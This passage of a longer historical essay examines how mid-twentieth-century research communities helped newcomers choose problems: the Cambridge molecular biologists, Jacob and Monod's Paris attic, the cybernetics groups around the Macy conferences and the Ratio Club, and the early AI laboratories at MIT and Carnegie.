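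The unit grew from four people in 1950 to about 40 by 1960, according to the American Crystallographic Association. A Soviet delegation once asked Perutz how he had planned it, and was disappointed to hear that it had grown haphazardly and he let people do what interested them. In 1962 the unit merged with other groups to form the Laboratory of Molecular Biology. The new laboratory's board seldom met and never directed research, but it worked hard to attract and keep talented young people.

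The senior scientists were therefore mostly judging people. In a 1963 proposal to the MRC, the heads of the Laboratory of Molecular Biology asked for space for Leslie Orgel, a theoretical chemist who wanted to do experiments on the origin of life. They had known him for seven years and praised his judgment and imagination. They admitted that the work was a gamble and would not give definitive answers for some time, but said the same had been true of molecular biology when the MRC first backed their unit. Judging people this way is sensible when hiring a scientist who already has research taste, but it doesn't help others acquire it.

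### "Completely mad sessions"

A newcomer could acquire some research taste by listening to Francis Crick and Sydney Brenner. Crick was a physicist who had designed naval mines during the war, and Brenner had trained in medicine in South Africa. They shared an office for about twenty years from 1956. Cobb (2026) describes in *From 'mad sessions' to a molecular bio revolution* how they talked nearly every day, with a rule that either could say whatever came into his head. Brenner admitted that most of what they said was complete nonsense. Crick thought the most important part was attacking each other's ideas, because good ideas develop by getting rid of false ones.

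In *The importance of conversation for science*, Brenner estimated that a new idea of his was at least half wrong. In Crick's office, he could find out within minutes which parts were wrong. Delbrück's students also met with disbelief, but Crick and Brenner could answer each other as equals and try again the same morning. In *What makes a good collaboration?*, Crick said he liked people to contradict him as long as they were right reasonably often.

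At the Cambridge laboratory, Brenner refused to organise formal journal clubs. For a year he gave people five minutes' notice to come and explain their work to him, because he thought anyone who needed longer to prepare didn't know what they were doing. The Americans disliked this. On Saturday mornings people from all over the building met for coffee in the sterilising kitchen, and once a year everyone attended a week of seminars at which Crick asked searching questions. Perutz made scientists share instruments, partly to save money and partly to force them to talk. Beginners could therefore hear experts criticise half-formed ideas, which published papers usually leave out.

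### The gossip test

Crick also had a method for finding a subject. After the war he noticed that he kept telling friends about science he was not working on, and concluded that "what you are really interested in is what you gossip about." Medical Hypotheses (2007) quotes this "gossip test" from his memoir. According to Live Science's *Francis Crick*, he mostly gossiped about the mind and Schrödinger's *What Is Life?*, so he spent two years at a tissue culture laboratory learning some biology.

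The test measures interest, but doesn't show whether a problem is soluble. Crick used it to identify two subjects. In one, he and Watson found the structure of DNA within a few years, but in the other, he was still exploring the basis of consciousness shortly before he died in 2004. He was equally interested in both, so the difference probably had more to do with how ready each subject was.

Crick knew that the gossip test left out the hard part, which was choosing the actual problem. In Web of Stories' *Which field of science is the right one for you?*, he said that how to do this was "almost impossible to describe." He compared it to investing, where an adviser must first ask how much risk the client wants to take, and added that someone with independent money can take more. An article in Medical Hypotheses warns that following the gossip test could be career suicide, because a breakthrough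 in an unfashionable field may earn less credit than routine work in a popular one. People in Perutz's unit could follow their interests more safely because the MRC carried much of that risk.

### How Brenner chose a worm

Brenner's best-known choice of problem is unusually easy to study because he wrote down his reasons before he had any results. By the end of 1962, he and Crick thought that most of the classical problems of molecular biology had been solved. Hobert Lab's *Worm History* reproduces the letter he sent Perutz on 5 June 1963, while the MRC was asking about the laboratory's plans. Brenner wrote that so many biochemists were entering the field that they would work out the remaining chemical details without him, and he wanted to move on to the nervous system and to development, the process by which a fertilised egg becomes an animal. Many other molecular biologists had the same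 idea, he wrote, but the great difficulty was that nobody had clearly defined the problem, so nobody knew the right experimental approach.

Brenner then asked why molecular biology had succeeded. Geneticists had reduced complicated traits such as eye colour to simple units by linking each gene to one enzyme. Phages had shown the essentials of heredity in a form that was easy to experiment on. The field also had central ideas about DNA and proteins. The study of development had nothing comparable, so he proposed to look for its units. He would start with mutant bacteria that grow at 37°C but not at 44°C, and find out which step of cell division failed in each. In the longer term, he hoped to "tame" a small animal, but he had not yet decided which.

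The next day, as de Chadarevian (1998), in *Of Worms and Programmes*, recounts, MRC officers objected that this was "pure" rather than "molecular" biology. Brenner insisted that he would make the study of development molecular. By October the small animal had become the centre of the plan, and the formal proposal listed what he needed from it:

- a short life cycle
- easy cultivation
- a body small enough to handle in large numbers, like a microbe
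- few enough cells to trace every one
- suitability for genetic crosses

Apart from the cells, the list nearly described phage. Brenner was using phage as an exemplar and asking which animal he could study in the same way.

Brenner's candidate was *Caenorhabditis briggsae*, a worm about a millimetre long with roughly a thousand cells. It matures in three and a half days. Nearly all are hermaphrodites that fertilise themselves, so a single mutant can found a stock, but about one in a thousand is male, which makes crosses possible. He went on to test around sixty species, some from his backyard, before settling on its relative *C. elegans*. Other biologists had already grown that worm in the laboratory, and it would eat *E. coli*. He did not choose it for its transparent body and very small genome, though both later proved to be great advantages.

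Brenner proposed to begin by identifying every cell in the worm and tracing its ancestry. John Sulston and his colleagues published the complete lineage in 1983, twenty years later. In 1986 another team in the laboratory published a map of the worm's 302 nerve cells and their roughly 8,000 connections. Watson had thought the project mad and said he would not have given Brenner a penny for it. In *The freedom to work without short-term justification*, Brenner doubted that he could have done the work for a funder that wanted quick results. He thought the MRC had trusted the laboratory because of its earlier successes. De Chadarevian adds that Perutz and his board saw the new building as vital to keeping Brenner in Cambridge, so the building's approval is only weak evidence that anyone else thought the worm was a good problem.

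One of the arguments for changing direction now looks wrong. Perutz, Crick and the other heads told the MRC that the classical field probably held no more discoveries as important as messenger RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions to the cell's protein-making machinery. But in 1970 researchers discovered an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, which many biologists greeted with incredulity (Olby 1990, *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*). Brenner's criteria for an organism held up much better than this forecast, though they didn't predict everything the worm would be useful for. Researchers first chose it for studying the nervous system and then found it useful for studying many other processes (Ankeny 2001).

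### Ideas by post

The Cambridge scientists also tested ideas on people elsewhere. George Gamow, the physicist whose direct DNA code everyone had rejected, founded the RNA Tie Club, with twenty members to match the twenty amino acids in proteins. The National Library of Medicine's *Defining the Genetic Coding Problem, 1954-1957* describes how Crick used the club as a sounding board. The full club never met, but members circulated drafts.

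The most famous was an 18-page note that Crick circulated early in 1955, *On Degenerate Templates and the Adaptor Hypothesis*. Gamow had suggested that amino acids fit directly into differently shaped cavities along the DNA. In his scheme, each pair of bases (the chemical letters of DNA) helped to form two adjacent cavities, so some amino acids could never be neighbours in a protein. Fry (2022), in *Crick's Adaptor Hypothesis and the Discovery of Transfer RNA*, explains that Crick checked this against newly determined protein sequences and concluded that the scheme was probably wrong. Crick also saw nothing in the shape of DNA that could distinguish similar amino acids. DNA did have a specific pattern of hydrogen bonds, the weak links that hold its two strands together. He therefore proposed that a special enzyme joins each amino acid to a small adaptor molecule, which then binds in the right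 place through hydrogen bonds.

Crick was right, but the feedback he got was poor. Watson wrote back, "Dislike adapters." That April, Gamow and another member discussed the code at a conference without mentioning the idea. Crick presented it to biochemists in London in 1956. Brenner recalled 58 years later that they called it ridiculous, saying they would already have found the twenty enzymes it required if those existed.

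Meanwhile Mahlon Hoagland and Paul Zamecnik in Boston, who had never heard of the hypothesis, were discovering the enzymes and the adaptors, which biologists now call transfer RNA. Crick and Zamecnik attended the same conference in June 1956, but Zamecnik left before Crick's talk, and Crick either missed Zamecnik's or didn't see what it implied. Fry concludes that the hypothesis had little effect on working scientists, while the experiments had an immediate one. Olby notes that Hoagland and Zamecnik had originally favoured a rival theory, in which enzymes alone put amino acids in order. They succeeded despite this poor choice of theory because they chose their experiments well. They had a way to make proteins in a test tube and could take the system apart piece by piece.

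Crick's next scheme shows the opposite problem. A cell that reads bases three at a time must start at the right base. In *Comma-less Codes* (1956), Crick, John Griffith and Orgel supposed that only some triplets have a meaning, and that reading from the wrong starting point never produces one of them. Of the 4³ = 64 triplets, AAA and the other three repeats can't have a meaning, because a row of identical bases looks the same from any starting point. The other 60 fall into 20 sets of three, such as ACG, CGA and GAC. A code can use only one triplet from each set, because ACGACG contains all three. That allows at most 20 meaningful triplets, exactly the number of amino acids. The argument is beautiful, but in 1961 experimenters found that a run of identical bases does specify an amino acid.

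The club also couldn't correct mistakes that its members shared. In *Some Footnotes on Protein Synthesis* (December 1959), Crick and Brenner were still trying to resolve puzzles that arose because they assumed, like most of their colleagues, that the RNA in ribosomes (the cell's protein-making particles) carried the genetic message. Brenner soon took part in the experiments that disproved this assumption.

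### Two problems in one attic

The Paris group had plenty of contact with the phage workers. In *Enzymatic Adaptation and Allosteric Transitions*, Monod (1965) recalled reading the phage workers' first papers avidly. When he joined André Lwoff's department at the Pasteur Institute in 1945, he was tempted to give up his own subject and "join the church." He attended the Cold Spring Harbor symposium the next year but kept studying why bacteria make the enzyme that breaks down lactose, the sugar in milk, only when lactose is present. He called this *enzyme induction*.

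François Jacob had given up a career in surgery because of war wounds. He arrived in 1950 and, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Dans le grenier du prix Nobel Pasteur*, took up Lwoff's work on lysogeny, the dormant state of phage that Delbrück's group had neglected. In *Genetics of the bacterial cell*, Jacob (1965) remembered the attic laboratory for its "lucid criticism, nonconformism, and friendship." In Le Quotidien du Médecin's *François Jacob scientifique et penseur éclairé*, his colleague François Gros recalled lively lunchtime arguments among Jacob, Monod and Lwoff.

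Jacob studied dormant viruses and Monod studied an enzyme that breaks down lactose, and for years the two subjects seemed separate. In 1958, according to Academia Europaea's *CV of Jacob Francois*, genetic analysis revealed a remarkable analogy between them, and the two men began to work on it together. In both cases, certain genes stay switched off until something triggers them. Jacob and Monod explained this with a *regulator* gene, whose product, the *repressor*, blocks other genes by acting on a stretch of DNA near them called the *operator*. Lactose lifts the block on the enzyme's gene, and ultraviolet light can lift the block on the virus's genes.

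They could test this with mutants that make the enzyme all the time. If the regulator gene is broken, adding a working copy elsewhere in the cell should restore control, because the repressor can move through the cell. If the operator is broken, a second copy should not help, because an operator controls only the genes next to it. Jacob already had the tools to put two copies in one cell, because he had studied how bacteria pass genes to one another. The mutants fell into two groups with the predicted properties.

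Nobody could have assigned this problem in 1950. If Monod had joined the phage workers, Jacob might have had nobody nearby to compare notes with. The phage treaty had everyone study the same few viruses, while the researchers in the attic benefited from studying different things. But most researchers who work near each other on different problems probably never discover that those problems share a mechanism.

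### What three successes can show

The three groups worked quite differently:

| | Phage group | Cambridge | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the problem? | Largely Delbrück | Mostly the researchers themselves | Monod kept his own; Jacob took up Lwoff's |
| How fast did criticism come? | At seminars and meetings | Often within minutes | Often over lunch |
| What did people share? | Seven phages, one host and a course | Instruments, offices and a canteen | An attic and ideas about bacterial genes |
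| Who paid? | Charities, especially for cancer and polio | The Rockefeller Foundation and the MRC | The Pasteur Institute; Lwoff had earlier had a Rockefeller grant |

The Cambridge and Paris groups did superb work without a formal course, but both drew on what the phage workers had built, so their success doesn't show that the phage course was unnecessary. Watson came to Cambridge from the phage group, Monod learned from its papers and meetings, and Crick learned phage technique at the bench from his colleague Leslie Barnett. Cambridge also took in only a few dozen people in its first decade or so, many of them already trained, while the phage course taught hundreds. A course seems unnecessary where each newcomer can work beside an expert, but it is harder to do without when a field wants to recruit outsiders faster than its experts can take on apprentices.

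A habit that the three groups shared, such as frequent, blunt argument, did not necessarily help them succeed. Perutz believed that laboratories often fail because their scientists never talk to each other, and he may have been right. But if 80% of all laboratories argued like this and it made no difference to their success, three successful laboratories picked at random would still all have the habit about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). We would have to study unsuccessful laboratories to find out whether the habit was rarer among them. The scientists also didn't fit a single type. Chisholm describes Brenner as an academic prodigy, Crick as a late bloomer and Monod as unfocused.

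De Chadarevian suggests a more informative comparison, among several molecular biologists with similar backgrounds who each bet on an organism in the 1960s for studying development or the nervous system. Brenner chose the worm *C. elegans*, Benzer the fly, Streisinger the zebrafish, Gunther Stent the leech and William Dove slime moulds. Jacob also tried *C. elegans*, but gave it up over technical difficulties and switched to the mouse. He had a Nobel Prize by then, but could not get the money for the mouse institute he planned.

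## How did cybernetics bring in newcomers, and what came of it?

In the spring of 1948 Delbrück went to a conference in New York at the suggestion of the mathematician John von Neumann. Its subject was what people would soon call *cybernetics*, the study of feedback and control in machines, organisms and societies. The organisers expected him to become a regular member of their group, but he never went back, and in the 1960s he called the meeting "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane."

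*Feedback* occurs when a system's output affects its own later input. A thermostat measures a room's temperature and switches the heating on or off to bring it closer to the chosen setting. This feedback is *negative* because the response opposes the error. Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had worked on a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun. In 1943 he and two colleagues argued that apparently purposeful behaviour could have ordinary physical causes such as negative feedback. The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby had proposed a similar idea about the nervous system in 1940. If they were right, an engineer, a physiologist and an economist might all be studying the same thing. A newcomer therefore had a huge number of problems to choose from and very little guidance about which ones could be solved.

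### The Macy conferences

Delbrück had attended the fifth of ten conferences that the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation sponsored between 1946 and 1953. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch chaired all of them. The American Society for Cybernetics' *The Macy Conferences* lists 21 original core members, including Wiener, von Neumann and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson. A few guests joined them each time, and people gave talks, but the group spent much of its time arguing.

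A newcomer came as a guest, gave a talk and answered the core group's questions. If the members liked him, they might ask him to join. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist from Vienna, spoke on memory in 1949. The group received his talk politely and made him editor of its proceedings, allegedly so that he could practise his English. He found the conferences' title so daunting that he suggested replacing it with "cybernetics," the name of Wiener's new book. In 1947, two members had wanted the child psychiatrist Erik Erikson in the core group, but others thought his approach lacked rigour and kept him out. People without an invitation couldn't even listen. Jerome Lettvin, a young doctor, recalled in *Warren and Walter* that he and a friend once got in by inventing an excuse about sex hormones, and the members politely threw them out.

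The core members, especially the mathematicians and engineers, were demanding judges. The psychoanalyst Lawrence Kubie kept presenting his work even though they repeatedly told him it wasn't science. By the ninth meeting he was playing down the theory and describing himself as a naturalist who observed emotions. Alex Bavelas, a social psychologist, seems to have got more out of the meetings. He arrived in 1948 as a follower of Gestalt psychology, which studies how people perceive whole forms. Three years later he presented experiments on communication in small groups, using more precise concepts borrowed from information theory. He is probably the best example of someone the conferences helped to find a research problem. But in 1952 the engineer Julian Bigelow warned the social scientists that their fascination with mathematics had led them into a trap. Some had apparently learned to admire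 the mathematicians' results without learning when to apply them.

Delbrück's contempt is weak evidence against the conferences, since he told almost everyone that he didn't believe a word of their work, and the first day of this meeting was about language. Still, he had a reason to be disappointed, because people at his own phage meetings discussed experiments that anyone else there could repeat.

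Outsiders had to rely on the published proceedings, and the first five conferences had none. The volumes for the next four included the discussions, so readers could follow experts' half-finished arguments, which few fields offered. The volume for the tenth contained only papers, because one of the editors thought the discussion had so little content that he threatened to resign if it was published.

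### Is the brain analogue or digital?

One argument ran through most of the series. In 1943 McCulloch and the young logician Walter Pitts had described an idealised nerve cell that fires when the number of active inputs reaches a threshold and otherwise stays silent. A cell with two inputs and a threshold of two fires only when both are active, so it computes "A and B." With a threshold of one, it computes "A or B." If some inputs can also prevent firing, a network of such cells can carry out any operation in elementary logic. This was a *digital* account of the brain, because every cell had only two states.

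At the first conference, the physiologist Ralph Gerard objected that the brain was much more *analogue*, meaning that it worked with continuously varying quantities, as a mercury thermometer does. Von Neumann and other mathematicians preferred the digital view. At the next meeting, participants tried to define some related terms from Gestalt psychology, but hardly anyone agreed on them, so they put off the discussion until Wolfgang Köhler, one of the school's founders, could attend. He came a year later and explained perception in terms of continuous fields in the brain. Pitts and McCulloch told him that his theory had no empirical basis, and a long argument followed. The psychologist Molly Harrower was so unhappy with his reception that she threatened to resign, and she had done so by 1949.

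That year the group settled one part of the argument. Von Neumann sent a message claiming that the brain had too few neurons to account for human abilities, so something else, such as the chemistry inside each neuron, must add to its power. The claim pleased the physiologists, but Pitts ended the debate by showing that von Neumann's calculation was invalid.

In 1950 Gerard opened the seventh conference with essentially the same objection he had made four years earlier. Bateson asked everyone to clarify what "analogue" and "digital" meant. The psychologist Heinrich Klüver complained that Köhler's fields and McCulloch's switches were both too abstract to explain how anyone sees. The group spent most of the remaining time on language and left the question open.

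Pitts could refute a calculation, but nobody had said what observation would show that the brain was digital. A nerve impulse is all-or-nothing, while the interval between two impulses can vary continuously, so both sides could cite the same cell as evidence. McCulloch knew that his network did not describe any real part of the brain. He wanted to show that something made of parts like neurons could think, and Gerard's evidence about real brains could not refute that. Lettvin later pointed out that even if a brain were such a network, and someone could record from any cell in it, working out which logical operation was being performed would be extremely hard. Luria and Delbrück's fluctuation test had settled a similarly stale dispute, but the Macy group found no comparable experiment in seven years. A newcomer watching the argument would have learned more about attacking a theory than about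 testing one.

### A club without professors

British researchers argued about the same question at the Ratio Club, which John Bates, a neurologist at the National Hospital in London, started in 1949. In *The Ratio Club*, Husbands and Holland describe it as a dining club for people who, in Bates's words, "had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared." Bates banned professors because he thought they would inhibit discussion, and expected members who became professors to resign. The rule was about rank, not age. Ashby was 46 and wondered how he had got in, while three other members were still working on their doctorates.

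At first, each member gave a short talk about his own research, in an order that Bates took from a table of random numbers. Later meetings usually had one or two topics. Ashby circulated a list of 28 questions, including which processes in the brain are analogue and which are digital. This improved on the Macy version of the question because it allowed different answers for different processes.

Members judged one another's ideas and did not always accept Ashby's. In 1950 he reasoned about how much information an animal's genes must contain. The physicist Thomas Gold replied that a single bit could produce the most complicated organisation once the machinery to produce it existed, and Ashby recorded the defeat in his journal. It is easier to test a half-formed idea on people who can't affect your promotion, and D. A. Sholl valued the club because he did not have to be on his guard there.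 Sholl protested when Ashby proposed a distinguished anatomist for membership, because he worked in that man's department.

As far as we know, Horace Barlow, a doctoral student in physiology at Cambridge, gained the most. Along with his invitation, Bates sent him papers by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, which were hard to find in Britain. Shannon had shown how to measure information in bits, and the mathematician Philip Woodward explained the theory to the club's biologists. Barlow realised that it gave physiologists a new quantity to measure, and began asking which information the senses pass on and which they discard. In a 1953 paper, he suggested that the frog's retina filters what the animal sees, with some cells acting as fly detectors. He worked on the problem for most of his career, and later traced much of his work to "those evening meetings."

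Barlow might have flourished without the club. He already worked in a leading laboratory, and Bates chose members partly for their brilliance. Seven members were or became Fellows of the Royal Society, but that is better evidence that Bates picked talented people than that his dinners helped them. The club also barely recruited. It closed its membership at 21, and members from outside London found it hard to justify the cost and time of attending. Regular meetings ended in 1955. At a reunion three years later, members suggested some younger people, but the suggestions led to nothing. The club left no transcripts, and Holland and Husbands (2011) conclude in *The origins of British cybernetics* that it influenced science through its members, while the later Macy conferences did so through their published discussions.

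### Apprentices in McCulloch's house

McCulloch also taught people by living and working with them. Lettvin met Pitts at the University of Chicago when Pitts was 15. Pitts had run away from home, had no high school diploma and attended classes without registering. Lettvin introduced him to McCulloch, and McCulloch and his wife Rook took both young men into their home. In *Jerome Lettvin*, Lettvin (1998) recalls that McCulloch and Pitts conceived their paper on idealised nerve cells there. Lettvin helped draw the figures without understanding the argument, but he said the long evenings first showed him what was at issue in studying the brain.

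McCulloch had accepted Pitts at once, and Wiener accepted him almost as quickly. When Lettvin brought Pitts to MIT in 1943, Wiener started explaining a proof at the blackboard. Pitts objected after about five minutes, and by the end of the hour Wiener was clearly going to take him on. In 1951 McCulloch gave up his professorship in Illinois to join Wiener and Pitts at MIT, and brought Lettvin with him.

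Students in the new laboratory learned a practical way to find research problems. Andrew (2011), who visited in the 1950s, recalls in *Jerome Y. Lettvin* that Lettvin loved designing experiments that would force people to revise accepted theories, and jokingly dedicated whole weeks to whichever scientist he was trying to refute. A student could copy this approach more easily than Lettvin's intuition, by taking a widely held belief, asking what evidence supported it, and looking for something earlier experiments had missed.

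The laboratory's work on frog vision shows how much patience this could require. Humberto Maturana had found in his doctoral research that only about 3% of the half-million fibres in a frog's optic nerve have an insulating sheath. Earlier researchers, including Barlow, had recorded only from those. Lettvin and Maturana tried for more than six months to record from the others. They used the standard test for an optic fibre, which was to switch a light on and off, and pushed the electrode further if nothing happened. One day the light had no effect, but the loudspeaker made a sound when Maturana reached towards the apparatus. The fibre was responding to his moving hand, which meant that the standard test had led them to reject the fibres they wanted. McCulloch and Pitts then suggested questions that required new tests, and in 1959 the four published the results as "What the Frog's Eye Tells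 the Frog's Brain."

Lettvin's stories should be treated with some caution. He claimed that Andrew had steered him towards frogs because Andrew opposed experiments on cats, but Andrew denied this. He also remembered the Macy conferences as a week each year at an inn in Princeton, though most were two-day meetings in New York.

Several students left with research problems to pursue. Robert Gesteland began studying smell at Pitts's suggestion. Pitts lost interest after two or three years, but Gesteland continued for eight more and became an authority on it. Rusty Bobrow wanted to write a thesis on how a branching nerve fibre might decode the timing of impulses. He was already getting interesting results when the mathematics department refused the topic because it was not well defined, and he left without the degree. About twenty years later, another student earned a doctorate in electrical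 engineering and computer science for work on a version of the same problem. Lettvin may have recognised a good problem early, but Bobrow's department judged it by different standards.

Apprenticeship also made students dependent on a few personal relationships. In 1952 Wiener abruptly cut all ties with McCulloch, Pitts and Lettvin, after what Lettvin called a personal misunderstanding. McCulloch lost the mathematician he had come to MIT to learn from. Pitts suffered far more, because Wiener had become the father he never had. Pitts gradually withdrew from everyone and burned his work.

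### The Biological Computer Laboratory

In 1958 von Foerster, who had edited the Macy conference proceedings, founded the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois to try to give cybernetics a permanent home. Umpleby (2008), in *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States*, calls it the leading American centre for cybernetics in the 1960s and early 1970s. Maturana visited often, and Ashby moved there from England.

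Students there helped to run courses and write books, so they had to decide which ideas were worth teaching. In 1974, a year before finishing his doctorate, one of these students, Umpleby, contributed a piece called "On Making a Scientific Revolution" to *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*, a book that von Foerster edited. This was unusual responsibility for a student and good practice in comparing and explaining ideas, but probably worse practice in choosing problems that could be solved. A student who wrote a bad chapter might never find out, especially if his readers were his teachers and friends, whereas a beginner who mishandled phage would.

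The laboratory did help open up a new subject. In 1974 von Foerster coined the term *second-order cybernetics* for the study of systems that include the people observing them, a problem the Macy group had explicitly discussed only once. By then the laboratory was losing its funding, and von Foerster retired in 1976. Umpleby names five of the laboratory's graduates, including himself, but does not say how many of its graduates found lasting research problems.

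### Why cybernetics did not last as a discipline

Whitaker (2003), in *The Macy Conferences*, doubts that cybernetics was ever a coherent discipline. He argues that a single meeting in 1942 had already introduced most of its central ideas, and that the conferences mainly spread them. The mathematicians and psychologists who attended stayed in their own disciplines. When McCulloch summarised what the group had agreed on after ten conferences, he could say only that they knew one another a bit better and had learned "to fight fair in our shirt sleeves."

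The most convincing explanation is that cybernetics had no exemplar for newcomers to build on and nothing like the phage group's shared organisms. Ashby's *homeostat* came closest. It had four connected units, each with a pivoting magnet whose position affected the other three. If a magnet swung too far, the machine kept switching some of its own settings more or less at random until all four stayed within range. Ashby thought animals adapt in a similar way.

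The homeostat worked, but it was hard to see how to extend it. Suppose a random setting has a 50% chance of keeping any one variable in range, independently of the others. A machine with n variables then needs 2ⁿ attempts on average. With four variables that is 16 attempts, but with 40 it is about a trillion, which would take about 35,000 years at one attempt per second. The psychologist William Hick had questioned Ashby's reasoning before the machine existed, and Ashby admitted that he had no rigorous proof that such a search would succeed. When he presented the homeostat at the ninth Macy conference, Pitts and Bigelow challenged him to explain in what sense it learned. Ashby built another machine out of randomly connected parts, but never got it to demonstrate his theories fully. An exemplar has to suggest further problems that students can solve, but even Ashby couldn't work out how to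 extend the homeostat.

Frog vision was a more promising subject because researchers on both sides of the Atlantic studied it and could check and improve on one another's recordings. But a student who wanted to continue this work had to become a neurophysiologist, and could ignore most of what the Macy group had discussed.

Umpleby also blames the lack of agreement about fundamentals, and adds that universities organised by discipline rarely kept a cybernetics programme after its founder retired. Later researchers therefore reinvented some of its ideas. The Mansfield Amendment, partly an attempt to calm campuses during the Vietnam War, made matters worse by cutting off military funding for research without a military mission, including von Foerster's. But this happened nearly twenty years after the Macy conferences ended without agreement. The Cold War had also helped the field. Americans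 founded the American Society for Cybernetics in 1964 partly because they feared a "cybernetics gap" with the Soviet Union, and a government grant helped the society start a journal.

Artificial intelligence was a more direct competitor. Umpleby dates the split to a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, after which people who wanted to understand the brain had little to do with people who wanted to write useful programs. AI attracted members of McCulloch's circle, including Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. It probably drew talented students away from cybernetics, but it can't explain why the Macy group had failed to agree three years before Dartmouth.

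Some people regard the outcome as a success because other fields absorbed the ideas of cybernetics. Wiener's work on control became part of electrical engineering, and von Neumann's and Alan Turing's work became part of computer science. The historian Steve Heims, whose research is the source of much of what is known about the conferences, was mainly interested in the group's influence on American social science. Mead, who had attended the conferences, was disappointed. In 1968 she said that the group had expected a common language to lead to real interdisciplinary research, and "instead, the whole thing fragmented."

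Other fields absorbed the ideas of cybernetics, which spread them but did little for a student who wanted to work on them all together. Such a student had to join an established department and choose problems its members considered good. Barlow could do that because physiologists could check his claims about the retina. The American Society for Cybernetics kept the name and tried to remain independent. In 1987 its members decided to focus almost entirely on second-order cybernetics, hoping to bring about a scientific revolution, and membership fell to about a hundred.

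## How did early AI laboratories teach students to choose problems?

Artificial intelligence drew on some of the same people and ideas as cybernetics, but its founders expected to settle questions about the mind by writing programs. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They thought ten well-chosen scientists could make a significant advance in one summer. They wrote that computers might be too slow, but that the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have."

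John McCarthy, who had the idea for the meeting and chose the name "artificial intelligence," recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* (McCarthy, 1987) that the grant came late, that almost everyone stayed only briefly in the summer of 1956, and that there was no real joint work. People who already worked on AI mostly continued with their own approaches, and the others didn't take it up. Only two groups had results from programs: Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, whose program proved theorems in logic, and Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose program learned to play checkers.

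The meeting did produce one good problem for a newcomer. Marvin Minsky suggested writing a program to prove theorems in geometry, because it could use a diagram to guide its reasoning. For example, it need not try to prove two angles equal if they are clearly unequal in the diagram. Herbert Gelernter, who had just finished a doctorate in physics, took up the project at IBM that September and had a working program by 1959. He could tell whether a proof was correct, and the program could use the diagram to reject bad steps quickly. Few problems in AI had both advantages, and the two leading schools tried to supply them in different ways.

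### Toy blocks at MIT

Minsky and McCarthy started an AI group at MIT in the late 1950s. McCarthy soon left for Stanford, and Seymour Papert, a mathematician who had worked with the child psychologist Jean Piaget, became Minsky's partner. They often set students problems in a *microworld*, a simplified artificial setting in which a student could build and test a program. Minsky and Papert admitted that almost any statement about such a world would be false of the real one. They hoped microworlds would be useful anyway, as frictionless planes are in physics.

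The best-known microworld was a table of toy blocks, and it sometimes worked very well. In 1968 the MIT student Adolfo Guzmán wrote a program that worked out which surfaces in a line drawing of a pile of blocks belonged to the same block. It used rules of thumb about the corners where lines meet. Three years later David Huffman and Max Clowes, working separately and outside MIT, explained why corners are informative. Each line in such a drawing can have one of four meanings: an edge that sticks out, an edge that folds in, or the boundary of a block lying to one side of the line or the other. Two lines meet at an L-shaped corner, and three lines meet at each of the three other common types. That allows 4² + 3 × 4³ = 208 combinations of meanings, but only 18 of them can occur in a picture of simple solid blocks. David Waltz, another MIT student, then added shadows and cracks. His program deleted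 any meaning that conflicted with the neighbouring corners, which often left only one interpretation of the whole drawing.

Students worked on shared drawings, much as the phage group worked on shared organisms. They could try a new idea on the same drawings the last person had used and see exactly what it added.

Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, which he wrote for his thesis around 1970, made a much bigger impression. A user typed ordinary English, and a simulated arm moved coloured blocks and pyramids around on a screen. The command "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" could mean that the pyramid is already on the block and should go into the box, or that the block is in the box and the pyramid should go on top of it. The program could check where the objects were and choose the reading that fitted. It then planned the move, first finding somewhere to put any object that was in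 the way. It also kept a record of its goals, so when the user asked why it had moved something, it could look up the goal that had required the move.

Earlier programs had handled grammar, meaning or planning separately, and Winograd showed that combining them solved problems none could solve alone. Other students learned from his thesis to admire complete systems that gave striking demonstrations. The topic was also excellent by ordinary standards, because Winograd could finish the program and anyone could see that it worked.

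But a demonstration couldn't show how much of the success came from the simplicity of the blocks world. In that world, "on" has one meaning that a program can check, and the objects are few enough to list. Someone who wanted a program to discuss a newspaper article would have to start almost from scratch. Winograd later said that the pressure to have something to demonstrate had produced "Potemkin villages," with too little behind them to work more generally. A student who copied his taste would choose problems small enough to program completely, and might never find out whether the method worked on anything larger.

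### Thinking aloud at Carnegie

Newell and Simon worked in Pittsburgh, at what became Carnegie Mellon University. They wanted to explain human thought, so they needed programs that solved problems the way people do. They gave people puzzles, asked them to think aloud, and compared the transcripts with a program's record of its steps.

In one puzzle, each letter stands for a different digit, D is 5, and the solver must make this sum work:

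DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT

In the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5, a program could try all 9! = 362,880 ways of assigning the other nine digits. A person is more likely to start with the right-hand column, where 5 + 5 = 10, so T is 0 and 1 is carried. In the next column, R is the last digit of L + L + 1, so it must be odd. Further left, O + E gives O again, so E must be 0 or 9, and since T is already 0, E is 9. Both methods lead to 526,485 + 197,485 = 723,970, but Newell and Simon would learn nothing about people from the first.

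This standard gave a student far more feedback than a successful demonstration could. A single transcript might contain dozens of remarks, and the student could check each one against what the program was doing at that point. But a student could make a program fit almost any transcript by giving it enough adjustable parts. Newell (1973), in *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win*, praised Donald Dansereau's Carnegie thesis, which avoided this problem. Dansereau had simulated how people work out products such as 17 × 638 in their heads. His model had at least half a dozen unknown quantities, such as the time it takes to move a number into memory. He measured each in a separate small experiment instead of adjusting them until the simulation fitted, so the final comparison was a real test of the model.

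Newell wrote the paper as a commentary on a symposium of psychology talks. He thought all the talks were excellent but worried that they would never form a coherent whole. Psychologists kept discovering phenomena (he listed 59) and then arguing over either-or questions (he listed 24). One question was whether the mind is analogue or digital, which the Macy group had argued about for years. Another dispute, about how people report sounds played to both ears at once, had produced hundreds of papers in 18 years and was still unsettled. He asked whether another thirty years of such work would produce a science of the mind.

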